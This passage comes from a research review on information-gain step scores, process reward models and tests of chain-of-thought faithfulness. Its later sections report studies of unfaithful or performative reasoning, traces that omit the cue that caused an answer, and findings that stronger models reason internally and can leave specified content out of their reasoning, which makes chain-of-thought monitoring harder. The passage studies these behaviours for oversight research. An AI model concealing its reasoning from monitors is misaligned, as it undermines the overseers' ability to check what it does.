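where Y is the correct answer. This looks like the step gain averaged over many questions, but p comes from a second model, called the *supervisor*. Ton and colleagues train the supervisor to predict the correct answer from the first model's partial reasoning. They then average the gains for each type of subtask, such as addition, or compare the gain of a single step with a threshold.

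The supervisor is trained on this model's reasoning, so it can predict the correct answer from text that would lead the model itself to a wrong one. For example, if the model always doubled the result of a multiplication, the supervisor could learn to halve it, and the wrong step would then have a high gain. The method therefore works best when mistakes are hard for the supervisor to reverse.

With exact probabilities, the average gain over all traces can't be negative, because extra text can't make a perfect predictor worse on average. A negative average must come from an imperfect supervisor or from averaging over only some of the steps or traces.

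### Mistakes the model was certain to make

Ton and colleagues compared information gain with two other methods. Math-Shepherd estimates V as the share of rollouts that end correctly. An *outcome reward model* is a classifier trained on whether final answers are right. Here it predicts from a partial trace whether the language model will succeed.

The first experiment used five simulated models that transform a list of five integers in five steps, each with errors at a different step. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the gain in wrong traces stayed positive until the faulty step and then turned negative. The other methods usually found the faulty step too, but they failed on the third model, which makes a mistake at step 3 exactly when the result of step 2 falls in a certain set. The outcome reward model could detect those results, so it predicted failure at step 2, before the mistake. Math-Shepherd's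 rollouts failed from every starting point, so they couldn't show where the mistake was.

This is a general limit on V. Like a routine calculation, a mistake that the model is certain to make doesn't change V.

The same problem appeared with a real model. Ton and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for two numbers, x and y, below 100,000. The model made most of its errors in the final sum, mainly when one number was large and the other small.

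| | 3x | 2y | 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 98% | 42% |
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Outcome reward model's predicted chance of success | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rollouts ending correctly (Math-Shepherd) | 6.8% | 5.9% | 0.07% |

The last three rows seem to cover only traces with wrong answers, since the model got the sum right 42% of the time overall but almost no rollouts after that step were correct. Rollouts from the first step onward mostly failed because x and y largely determined whether the model would get the sum right. Only information gain clearly identified the sum as the mistake. But a low gain is ambiguous, because a supervisor that could already add 3x and 2y would gain little information even from a correct sum.

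The next test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions in which every multiplication was wrong and everything else was right. They then selected from these so that subtraction, though always correct, appeared only in solutions with wrong final answers. The average information gain was 0.03 for multiplication and about 1 for addition, subtraction and division. The outcome reward model gave low scores to both multiplication (0.02) and subtraction (0.01), because both were associated with wrong final answers.

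Information gain can distinguish a faulty operation from one that merely occurs alongside it, but it did so much less clearly for individual steps. The method flagged 95% of the multiplications and also 62% of the correct subtractions.

### Steps that people judged

For the version published at the 2025 ICML conference, Ton and colleagues added a test on PRM800K. In this dataset, people labeled each step of a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition problems as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid but poor step).

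Correct steps (labelled positive) had the highest average information gain, 0.168, as predicted. But wrong steps (negative) still averaged 0.058, more than the −0.011 for neutral steps. Ton and colleagues say neutral steps score low because they contribute nothing useful. This is plausible, but it means a low gain is a better sign of an unhelpful step than of a false one.

They removed the neutral steps before testing whether the score could classify individual steps, which made the task easier. The table gives the results of that test and the earlier ones.

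| Test | Method | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third simulated model | Information gain | 98% | 6% | 96% |
| | Outcome reward model | 98% | 54% | 77% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Arithmetic | Information gain | 51% | 2% | 76% |
| | Math-Shepherd | 99% | 86% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Information gain | 95% | 62% | 72% |
| | Outcome reward model | 100% | 100% | 58% |
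| PRM800K | Information gain | 84% | 37% | 74% |
| | Outcome reward model | 55% | 18% | 69% |

The PRM800K test used equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, but most steps in an ordinary solution are correct. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, the method would, at the same rates, flag 84 of them and 333 correct ones, so only a fifth of the flagged steps would be mistakes. Ton and colleagues also chose the threshold using separate data, so classifying single steps still requires some labeled examples.

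### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can reach the correct final answer even when some of its steps are wrong. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked what keeps the Moon in orbit around Earth. The model writes that the Moon and Earth are both planets, then that gravity makes the Moon orbit Earth, and correctly answers "Earth's gravity". The first statement is false, but it doesn't affect the answer.

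In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) estimated how common this is. They had seven models answer grade-school science questions and used GPT-4 to check the reasoning. About 20% of the correct answers had at least one error in their reasoning. GPT-4's judgments correlated at 0.88 with human annotators' on 50 examples, so the estimate is probably roughly right for these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

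They also measured the probability of each model's own final answer after every sentence. In solutions by LLaMA-2 7B that contained a wrong step, 87% of the steps with a sharp drop in this probability were wrong. This figure leaves out solutions with no wrong steps, where any sharp drop would have been a false alarm, so it may overstate how reliably a drop signals a mistake. There was also no sharp drop at 62% of the wrong steps.

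The missed errors make sense if the model already favored its answer before reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained a small decision tree to detect faulty reasoning from the shape of the curve. They examined 109 faulty solutions that the tree had accepted, and in 90% of them the model had favored the same answer throughout. The curve can also rise during faulty reasoning. In one example, the model became more confident while calculating a number of neutrons by dividing the mass number by the atomic number instead of subtracting.

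### Comparing the correct answer with its strongest rival

A score based only on the correct answer can also rise while the model moves toward a wrong one. Suppose the Huhulian question has no answer options, and the model again misreads 24% as 20%. The table gives invented probabilities that the model will answer 7.2%, which is correct, or 6%, which results from the mistake.

| Text the model has so far | F for 7.2% | F for 6% | Gain for 7.2% since the start | Net gain since the start |
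|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.04 | 0.04 | | |
| + 30% own at least one television | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.69 | 0.00 |
| + 20% of that 30% own at least four | 0.12 | 0.40 | +1.10 | −1.20 |
| + so we multiply the two percentages | 0.16 | 0.80 | +1.39 | −1.61 |

At the mistake, the correct answer becomes four times as probable, perhaps because the model is now more likely to give a small percentage, but the wrong answer becomes twenty times as probable. The net gain is the correct answer's gain minus the wrong answer's gain, so it falls sharply.

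Royer and colleagues use this comparison in a measure called *Monte Carlo net information gain*. They sample many solutions to each question and divide the final answers into correct and wrong ones, judging programs by unit tests and database queries by their results. The measure is then

net(i) = highest ln F(i) among the correct answers − highest ln F(i) among the wrong answers

net gain(i) = net(i) − net(0)

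A step gets a positive label if its net gain exceeds a threshold, which Royer and colleagues set separately for mathematics, Python and database queries. Because net gain is cumulative, a label applies to the whole prefix, meaning that step and all the steps before it, as in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. In the example, a threshold slightly below zero would accept the first sentence and reject the other two. The third sentence would be rejected even though it describes the right method, because the prefix already contains the mistake. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes a similar comparison between correct answers and an incorrect one.

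Sampling several correct answers also helps when the correct answer can be worded in many ways. In one example from Royer and colleagues, the task is to write a database query that lists the titles of all fiction podcasts. The model wrote a correct query that differed from the reference. As its reasoning approached this query, the reference became less probable, so plain information gain scored good reasoning as bad. The net measure avoided this error because its list of correct answers included other valid queries.

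Royer and colleagues chose the highest-scoring answer on each side because averaging worked worse. As one correct wording becomes more probable, the others become less probable and pull the average down. When they tested how well the labels separated solutions with right and wrong final answers, averaging lowered balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two groups) from about 84% to between 69% and 77%.

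That test is a poor measure of whether the labels find the right step, since it rejects a solution if any step before the last has a negative label. A method could get a perfect score while giving a negative label to the wrong step in every failed solution, as long as that step wasn't the last and no step in a successful solution got a negative label.

Label quality also depends on the number of sampled answers. In a separate test on 100 mathematics problems, balanced accuracy was 69.8% with 5 answers, 74.2% with 30 and 77.9% with 512. On hard questions, the model may not find any correct answer. In one large set of complex database questions, it found a correct answer to only 37%.

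### What the labels are worth

Royer and colleagues used their labels to train *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, researchers use this term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. The results below are for the trained models, which may smooth out errors in the labels, so the results don't directly measure how accurate information gain is.

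The standard score on *ProcessBench* is F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the first as the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, and the second as the share of correct solutions that the model accepts. Accuracies of 65% and 85% would give an F1 of 73.7. A model that accepted every solution would score zero because it would never find an error.

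| Model | F1 on *ProcessBench* | Average accuracy when choosing among solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 41.1 | 48.0% |
| Plain information gain, 8B | 70.1 | 60.3% |
| Net information gain, 8B | 73.2 | 62.3% |
| QwenPRM, 7B | 75.0 | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward model, 8B | Not reported | 62.1% |

The F1 scores suggest that labels based on answer probabilities can teach a model to locate many errors without human labels for each step. The net version scored 3.1 points higher than plain gain and came within 1.8 points of QwenPRM, the best competing model of similar size. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the net labels scored 75.1.

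The last column instead shows how often the reward model's top-scoring solution has the right answer when it scores several complete solutions to each question. Averaged over seven benchmarks, this accuracy was 2 percentage points higher with net information gain than with plain gain. More than half of that difference came from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 57.7%. On AIME, it fell from 35.0% to 32.5%.

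The outcome reward model learned only whether each complete solution was right, yet on average it came within 0.2 points of the model trained on net step labels. Overall, step labels therefore barely improved the ability to choose a correct solution. The differences were larger on some benchmarks. The outcome model was 4.3 points better on PubMedQA, while the net model was 2.7 points better on BigCodeBench, which tests programming.

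Step labels may help more with unfamiliar questions. On a set of atomic physics problems outside the training data, the net model chose a correct solution 14.7% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the outcome model and 11.5% for a majority vote. These problems are one small part of one benchmark, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall average.

The main reason to want step labels is to find where a solution went wrong, and choosing among complete solutions doesn't test that. Royer and colleagues don't report an F1 score for the outcome model, which would have shown how much the labels helped. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes from its *ProcessBench* results that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. In its experiments, a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1, so the quality of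 automatic labels matters.

### Useful steps and correct steps

Even a perfect measure of gain would miss some mistakes, because a step's usefulness is different from its correctness, and a true step can be redundant. Prasad and colleagues measured how much each step of a solution raised the probability of its answer. Only 72.7% of good human-written solutions had a positive gain at every step. The share was 35–39% for solutions with an added repetition, paraphrase or irrelevant sentence. Of the good human-written solutions, 92% had a positive total gain over every three consecutive steps. A single step with no gain is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, but a long stretch without any gain is more suspicious.

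Judging steps only by correctness has the opposite weakness of overlooking whether a true step helps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that models rewarded for each sentence that agreed with the source text began to write correct sentences that added nothing. A true step can even lower V, as the inequality in Bachmann and colleagues' box problem did because it led toward a dead end.

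A false step may not change the final answer if the model corrects it later. In the hexadecimal problem, the model wrongly concluded that the number had 20 binary digits, then checked and found 19. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells its judge to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. The same step could count as correct under a score based on rollouts if the model usually recovers from it.

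A step that states the correct answer raises F even if it gives no reason to believe that answer. Royer and colleagues therefore leave out the last step when they test their labels. The answer can also appear in earlier steps, so a step with a large gain should get credit only after a check that it contains some reasoning.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, argue that usefulness is what a step score should measure. They define a prefix's gain as

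prefix gain = solve rate with the prefix − solve rate without it

Zhou and colleagues measured the cumulative change in V, but had other models continue the reasoning. They used six small "student" models, each of which wrote eight continuations per prefix. They cut the longest prefixes at 90% of the solution, before the final answer, so that the students couldn't just copy it.

The average gain rose with prefix length in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended incorrectly it stayed near zero at first and fell sharply later. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong reasoning may not be harmful immediately. But they grouped solutions by final answer, not by where the first mistake occurred, so many of the early prefixes may have contained no mistake.

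The gain also depends on which model continues the reasoning. The sets of useful prefixes overlapped more between student models with similar solve rates. A correct hint about the method may help a weak student model a lot and a strong one not at all.

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict these gains and used it to guide a search that repeatedly keeps the most promising partial solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B writing up to 100 candidates at a time, the search solved 73.6% of the MATH-500 problems. It solved 23.0% when guided by a process reward model meant to judge correctness. This is weaker evidence than it appears that scoring steps for usefulness works better than scoring them for correctness, because the process reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which themselves come from rollouts.

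A model trained to predict V instead of gain reached 53.0%. Subtracting the solve rate without the prefix can't explain this difference, because Zhou and colleagues trained their model only on comparisons between prefixes for the same problem. For each student, the subtracted rate is the same for both prefixes and cancels out. The improvement must come from something else, such as the training method or the use of several students.

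The search also shows that a useful solution can contain a mistake. One problem asks for the tangent to y = eˣ / (x + 1) at the point (1, e/2). The solution chosen by the usefulness model correctly finds the slope, e/4, and writes the equation y − e/2 = (e/4)(x − 1). It then simplifies this to y = (e/4)x + 3e/4, when the last term should be e/4. Almost everything before that line would help another model solve the problem. The usefulness model was trained only on prefixes that stopped before the final answer, which may be why it missed an error so close to the end.

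Another method scores each step's usefulness and correctness separately, then combines the scores. Prasad and colleagues tested this on grade-school problems with an older model, FLAN-T5-XXL, which solved 17.3% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem from the model. Selecting among these by the usefulness of their steps raised the share of problems solved to 18.7%, selecting by correctness raised it to 19.6%, and using both raised it to 20.5%. The differences between the three selection methods are small and could be due to chance.

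## What the curve shows about how the model reached its answer

Many people plot an answer curve to learn how the model reached its answer, but the conclusions they draw each need an assumption that the curve can't test. If the curve stays flat over a step, they may conclude that the step did nothing. If it stays flat over most of the trace, they may call the reasoning *post-hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it after settling on an answer, or *performative*, meaning that the model writes as if undecided when it has already settled, and conclude that the trace is unfaithful. If the curve rises, they may conclude that the model reached its answer by the argument it wrote down.

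### A flat step can still matter

Suppose the Huhulian solution includes a check after the multiplication: "Out of 1,000 Huhulians, 300 own a television, and 24% of 300 is 72, which is 7.2%." The table gives invented readings for two runs, one where the multiplication was right and one where it was wrong.

| Result of the multiplication | F for (D) before the check | F for (D) after the check |
|---|---|---|
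| 7.2% (correct) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 4.67% (a slip) | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Suppose the model makes an error in one run out of ten. Over all the runs, the check raises the average F from 0.88 to 0.98, which means about ten more correct answers per hundred. But the curve is flat at the check in the nine runs without an error, so anyone looking at just one of those would conclude that the check is useless. To measure how much a check helps, a researcher has to include runs that contain an error, or insert one deliberately.

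The continuation value, V, also stays flat over necessary steps that the model performs reliably, so a flat curve can't show that the model could have skipped a step.

F shows whether the model could have answered without the step, but not whether it would have relied on the step if it had continued. Suppose a model remembers that the answer is (D) and then also calculates 7.2%. F is high from the start. At the end of the trace, the model might take its answer from memory, from the calculation or from both, and the curve would look the same in all three cases. Changing the calculation to give 4.67% would help distinguish these cases. Garcia's test with wrong final lines showed that the text can override what some models could have worked out.

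A rise in the curve shows that the new text changed the model's prediction, but it doesn't show how. The text may have stated the answer, or its extra tokens may have allowed more computation that the model didn't write out. The text may also have been a justification for an answer that the model was likely to give for some other reason.

### Cutting and corrupting short traces

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested several of these possibilities separately. They sampled 100 traces per question on eight multiple-choice tasks. They measured how often the answer changed when they cut the trace short, and when they planted a mistake and let the model continue, as in the Huhulian example.

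An area between 0 and 1 summarizes each test. An area of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and a larger area means it changed the answer more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area when cutting the trace | Area when adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
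| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. On ARC Easy, one of the science sets, the low rate mostly reflects how easy the questions were. The model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so the two answers could differ at most about 8% of the time. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use its reasoning to reach its answers.

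Reasoning can strongly influence a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, but the area was the second largest in the table. The reasoning must have changed many answers, about as many for the worse as for the better.

In every task, adding a mistake to the trace had more effect than cutting it short. On ARC Easy the effect, measured by area, was more than three times as large. This suggests that the model uses its reasoning even when it could answer without it, so cutting the trace understates how much the text matters. The comparison isn't exact, because the model also rewrote the steps after the added mistake, which adds random variation. A false statement can also change an answer that a true one would only have made more likely.

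Two further tests checked for hidden causes of the improvement in accuracy. Replacing the trace with strings of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone couldn't explain the benefit. This result may not apply to current models, some of which gain from such filler. Having another model paraphrase the trace made almost no difference to accuracy, which is good evidence that the exact wording didn't carry a hidden code.

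Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and models of a given size changed them less often when the problems were easier. The researchers interpret this as less faithful reasoning in larger models. More directly, it shows that larger models could more often reach the same answer without the reasoning. The researchers note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers.

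### Causes that the trace leaves out

Testing faithfulness is easier when the researcher knows what caused the answer. To create this situation, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was X, a randomly chosen option. The other was a metadata block before the question, with a field that gave X as the answer.

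For the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the cue appeared in the trace as a reason for the answer. Mentioning the professor didn't count unless the trace also included a statement that this affected the answer. They also plotted the probability of the model's final answer after each step.

The curves were expected to be flat when the reasoning trace left out the cue, because the cue should already have settled the answer. The table shows the results.

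| Type of model | Trace gives the cue as a reason | Trace leaves out the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled (trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) | Curve often rises | Curve often rises |
| Trained to reason with reinforcement learning | Curve high and mostly flat | Curve high and mostly flat |

The shape of the curve depended on the type of model, not on whether the trace disclosed the cue, so a flat curve is poor evidence that a trace is unfaithful. If a model writes that it is choosing C because the professor chose C, the curve may be flat because the professor's opinion determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and the trace correctly reports this. The expert hint that Du and colleagues used also reduced the effect of the reasoning on the answer, since far fewer traces contained a consequential step.

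The rising curves are harder to interpret. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that an unfaithful trace can actively guide a model toward the cued answer. But *Reasoning Theater* found that forced answers work poorly in small distilled models, so some of the models may have favored the cued answer early without being able to give it when interrupted. The rise also often came at the last step, which may only have stated the answer. Cues aside, the distilled models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other models. Some of the switches to the cued answer could therefore be chance, in which case the cue had no influence for the trace to disclose.

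*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also separates post-hoc reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. It found that models that started with a strong belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithfulness was more likely when the initial belief was weak. If this holds generally, using flat curves to find unfaithful reasoning would pick out the wrong traces.

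A rising curve can show that the model needed its reasoning trace, but the trace may still leave out how the model got from the question to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) altered the reasoning of four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models to test whether traces were informative when the models depended on them. It found failures at each of the three levels of necessity it examined.

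### Comparing a probe with a reader

*Reasoning Theater* tests whether the model settles on an answer before its text shows this. It compares forced answers and probes with a text monitor, using partial traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, takes a partial trace and outputs the option that the text points to, or "N/A" if the text doesn't yet point to one.

The probes, the forced answers and the monitor were each scored by how often they matched the model's own final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate by this measure from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

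The researchers measured this difference by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace.

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences in slope, not in accuracy. If the probe were 20 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout the trace, the difference would be zero. The 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 therefore means only that the two methods improved at nearly the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the figures for GPQA-Diamond are about half those for MMLU-Redux, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is less sharp.

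One of the paper's examples asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. In another example, about the output of a line of Python 3, the answer the probe rated most likely changed around the time the model's reasoning mentioned a difference between versions of the language.

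A high probe reading doesn't by itself show that the model has settled on an answer. The researchers trained the probe to predict the final choice, so an ideal probe would give the probability that the model will eventually choose each option. That probability is more like V than F, and it could be high before the model has started to work out the answer. But on MMLU-Redux, the forced answers were also accurate early, so the model could usually give its final answer by then.

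It is less clear that the remaining text was for show. The monitor could name an answer only if the text pointed to one, so even an honest comparison of the options would widen the gap if the model didn't say which one it favored. The model could also have gone through the options again to check its first answer and ended up confirming it. The researchers describe performative reasoning as a failure to communicate, without claiming that the model intends to mislead. They point out that training mainly rewards correct answers and does little to encourage a model to be brief or to reveal early how confident it is.

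Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. This is strong evidence that most of the later text wasn't needed for accuracy on these questions. The later text could still have been checking the answer, since removing a check that seldom finds a mistake would barely change accuracy.

The researchers also looked at steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, these made up 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. The figures support the view that expressions of doubt are more common when the model is really uncertain. They don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief,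 because the rate in the confident traces was still a little under half the rate in the others.

The timing of those expressions was inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe as at other times, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shift. The results also changed with the window size, so they don't show whether writing "wait" changes the model's belief or reflects a change that has already happened.

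### Reading the correct answer from inner layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this technique on nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems.

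At the end of each step, they did the following:

1. They read the probability of the correct answer from the model's layers and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3.
2. They counted the text as having reached the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it so far.
3. They checked whether these two yes-or-no labels matched.

The labels matched at 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was what they call a *confabulated step*, a mismatch during which the answer's probability hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text that the model writes after settling on its answer. They say the name describes the timing and doesn't imply that the steps serve no purpose.

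The mismatches at 38% of steps can't all be taken as signs that the model had reached the answer early, because a mismatch also occurs when the text already contains the answer but the probability is below 0.3. That could easily happen, since the most likely token at the end of a step is the start of the next sentence. By the definition in the main text, such a step would count as confabulated if the probability stayed low. The mismatch type that most clearly shows an early answer is one where the probability locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. This type made up only 1.4% of the events and was absent in 85% of the cases of confabulated steps.

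The results for MMLU-Pro also suggest a measurement problem. All nine models had a match rate either above 0.89 or below 0.26. Qwen2.5's match rate was 0.90 with 7 billion parameters, 0.19 with 14 billion and 0.90 with 32 billion. The 14-billion model seems more likely to differ from the other two in how it formats its answers than in how it reasons.

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with two other methods for reading the layers, which agreed with it at about 75% and at least 99% of the steps tested. In another check, they found that the probability changed by less than 0.001 at 90.1% of the confabulated steps. This adds little, because a negligible change is part of the definition of a confabulated step.

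Their experiments on the text are more informative. When they replaced the text of purely confabulated steps (those that fit none of the other types), accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. This is good evidence that the models didn't depend on the content of the purely confabulated steps. However, 68.4% of the mismatched steps in a large sample fit more than one type, so the result may not apply to most of them.

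The researchers also cut traces short at purely confabulated steps, which gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same traces at random steps. They take this as a sign that the model had already finished the necessary reasoning. But if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there also keeps more of the reasoning. Comparing cuts at similar positions would control for this.

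To test whether the internal signal affects the answer, researchers altered the part of the model's activations that corresponds to the answer token. In the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. That is the highest figure across several intervention strengths, and the test used only 20 problems per set for models of this size. Altering this signal near the last layer also directly changes the answer token's score, so it would affect the output no matter where the model had made its decision.

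Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss answers that span several tokens or that the model stores in a more complex form. They conclude only that we shouldn't assume a trace shows, step by step, when the model formed its answer, not that long reasoning is empty. The early forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* support the same conclusion without relying on the logit lens.

### Stronger models need less written reasoning

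The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

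One of these properties is the model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes on the same measure.

This trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also improve this ability, which OpenAI calls an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity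 and this ability are strongly correlated.

As a result, flat curves should become more common on any fixed set of questions. The table shows invented readings for two models given the same Huhulian solution.

| Text the model has so far | F for (D), weaker model | F for (D), stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| + 30% own at least one television | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| + 24% of that 30% own at least four | 0.33 | 0.98 |
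| + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| + the answer is (D) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The stronger model's text may describe its method accurately even though only the first curve looks like real reasoning, because the stronger model may also multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally. Comparing generations of models by how flat their curves are therefore confuses capability with the faithfulness of their traces. Using harder questions for stronger models, so that F starts low for both, would reduce this problem.

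A stronger model can also do more of the remaining work right after the researcher cuts off its reasoning. F may then jump when the text sets up a calculation, before the text completes it. The jump shows where this model stopped needing more text, which may be several steps before a reader could find the answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that on hard enough tasks, models have to use the written trace as working memory, which gives a monitor something to read. A low F before the reasoning and a high F after it suggest that a question is hard enough for a given model to need the trace. Fewer questions will be as models improve, which matters for people who rely on traces. Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although 凤凰网 notes that they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests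 used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

### Evidence for stronger claims

A researcher who wants to make a stronger claim than the curve supports has to change something and check whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internals. The table lists the evidence each stronger claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
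|---|---|---|
| The model could already answer before this step | Forced answers that agree across several prompts, ideally with a probe that gives the same result | Whether the model used the step anyway |
| The answer depends on what the step says | Changing the step's result and seeing whether the answer follows | Whether the original, correct step was necessary |
| The step changed how the run ended | Resampling the step and comparing the final answers | Whether the model would have had the same idea later |
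| A check is useful | Planting an error before the check and seeing whether the model corrects it | How often the model makes such errors by itself |
| An internal signal determines the answer | Altering the signal that a probe detects and seeing whether the answer changes in the predicted way | Whether the change also disrupted something else |
| The trace leaves out a real cause | Adding a cue and comparing many runs with and without it | Whether the trace leaves out other causes |

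Edits are the easiest of these tests to run, and they can show that the model uses a step even where the curve is flat. But they can also produce text that the model would never write, and its answer may then change because the text is unusual rather than because the content is different. When later steps restate the original result, the researcher has to change those too, or the model can recover the answer from them.

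Resampling avoids unnatural text because the model writes the replacements itself. In the *Thought Anchors* example, it also showed the importance of the planning sentence, which forced answers did not. Its main drawback is the amount of compute it needs, which *Reasoning Theater* warns can be prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long traces. Resampling may therefore be practical only for a few selected steps.

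Trained probes take little compute to run and can detect an answer that the model hasn't written. However, a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may not use. Altering the activations can test whether it does, preferably at an early layer and with a comparison change of the same size in an unrelated direction. If only the targeted change changes the answer, the probe has probably found something the model uses.

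None of these tests can show that a whole trace is faithful. Tests with cues come closest to checking faithfulness directly, because the researcher knows one cause of the answer and can see whether the trace mentions it. But even traces that mention the professor's opinion every time could leave out another influence that nobody tested.

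## Using the score as a training reward

Researchers can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several traces for each question, each trace gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write traces like the ones with higher rewards. The usual reward, for a correct final answer, requires an automatic way to check answers, which is easy for a number but hard for a proof. A reward based on the probability of the reference answer doesn't require this check, only the reference answer.

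Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, let the model write a complete response, replace its answer with the reference answer, and score the reference answer by teacher forcing. The reward is therefore ln F after the complete trace. The model doesn't have the reference answer while it writes the trace, so it can't copy that answer.

### One reward for the whole trace

The table shows invented readings for four traces that a model might write for the Huhulian question. The *advantage* is a trace's reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

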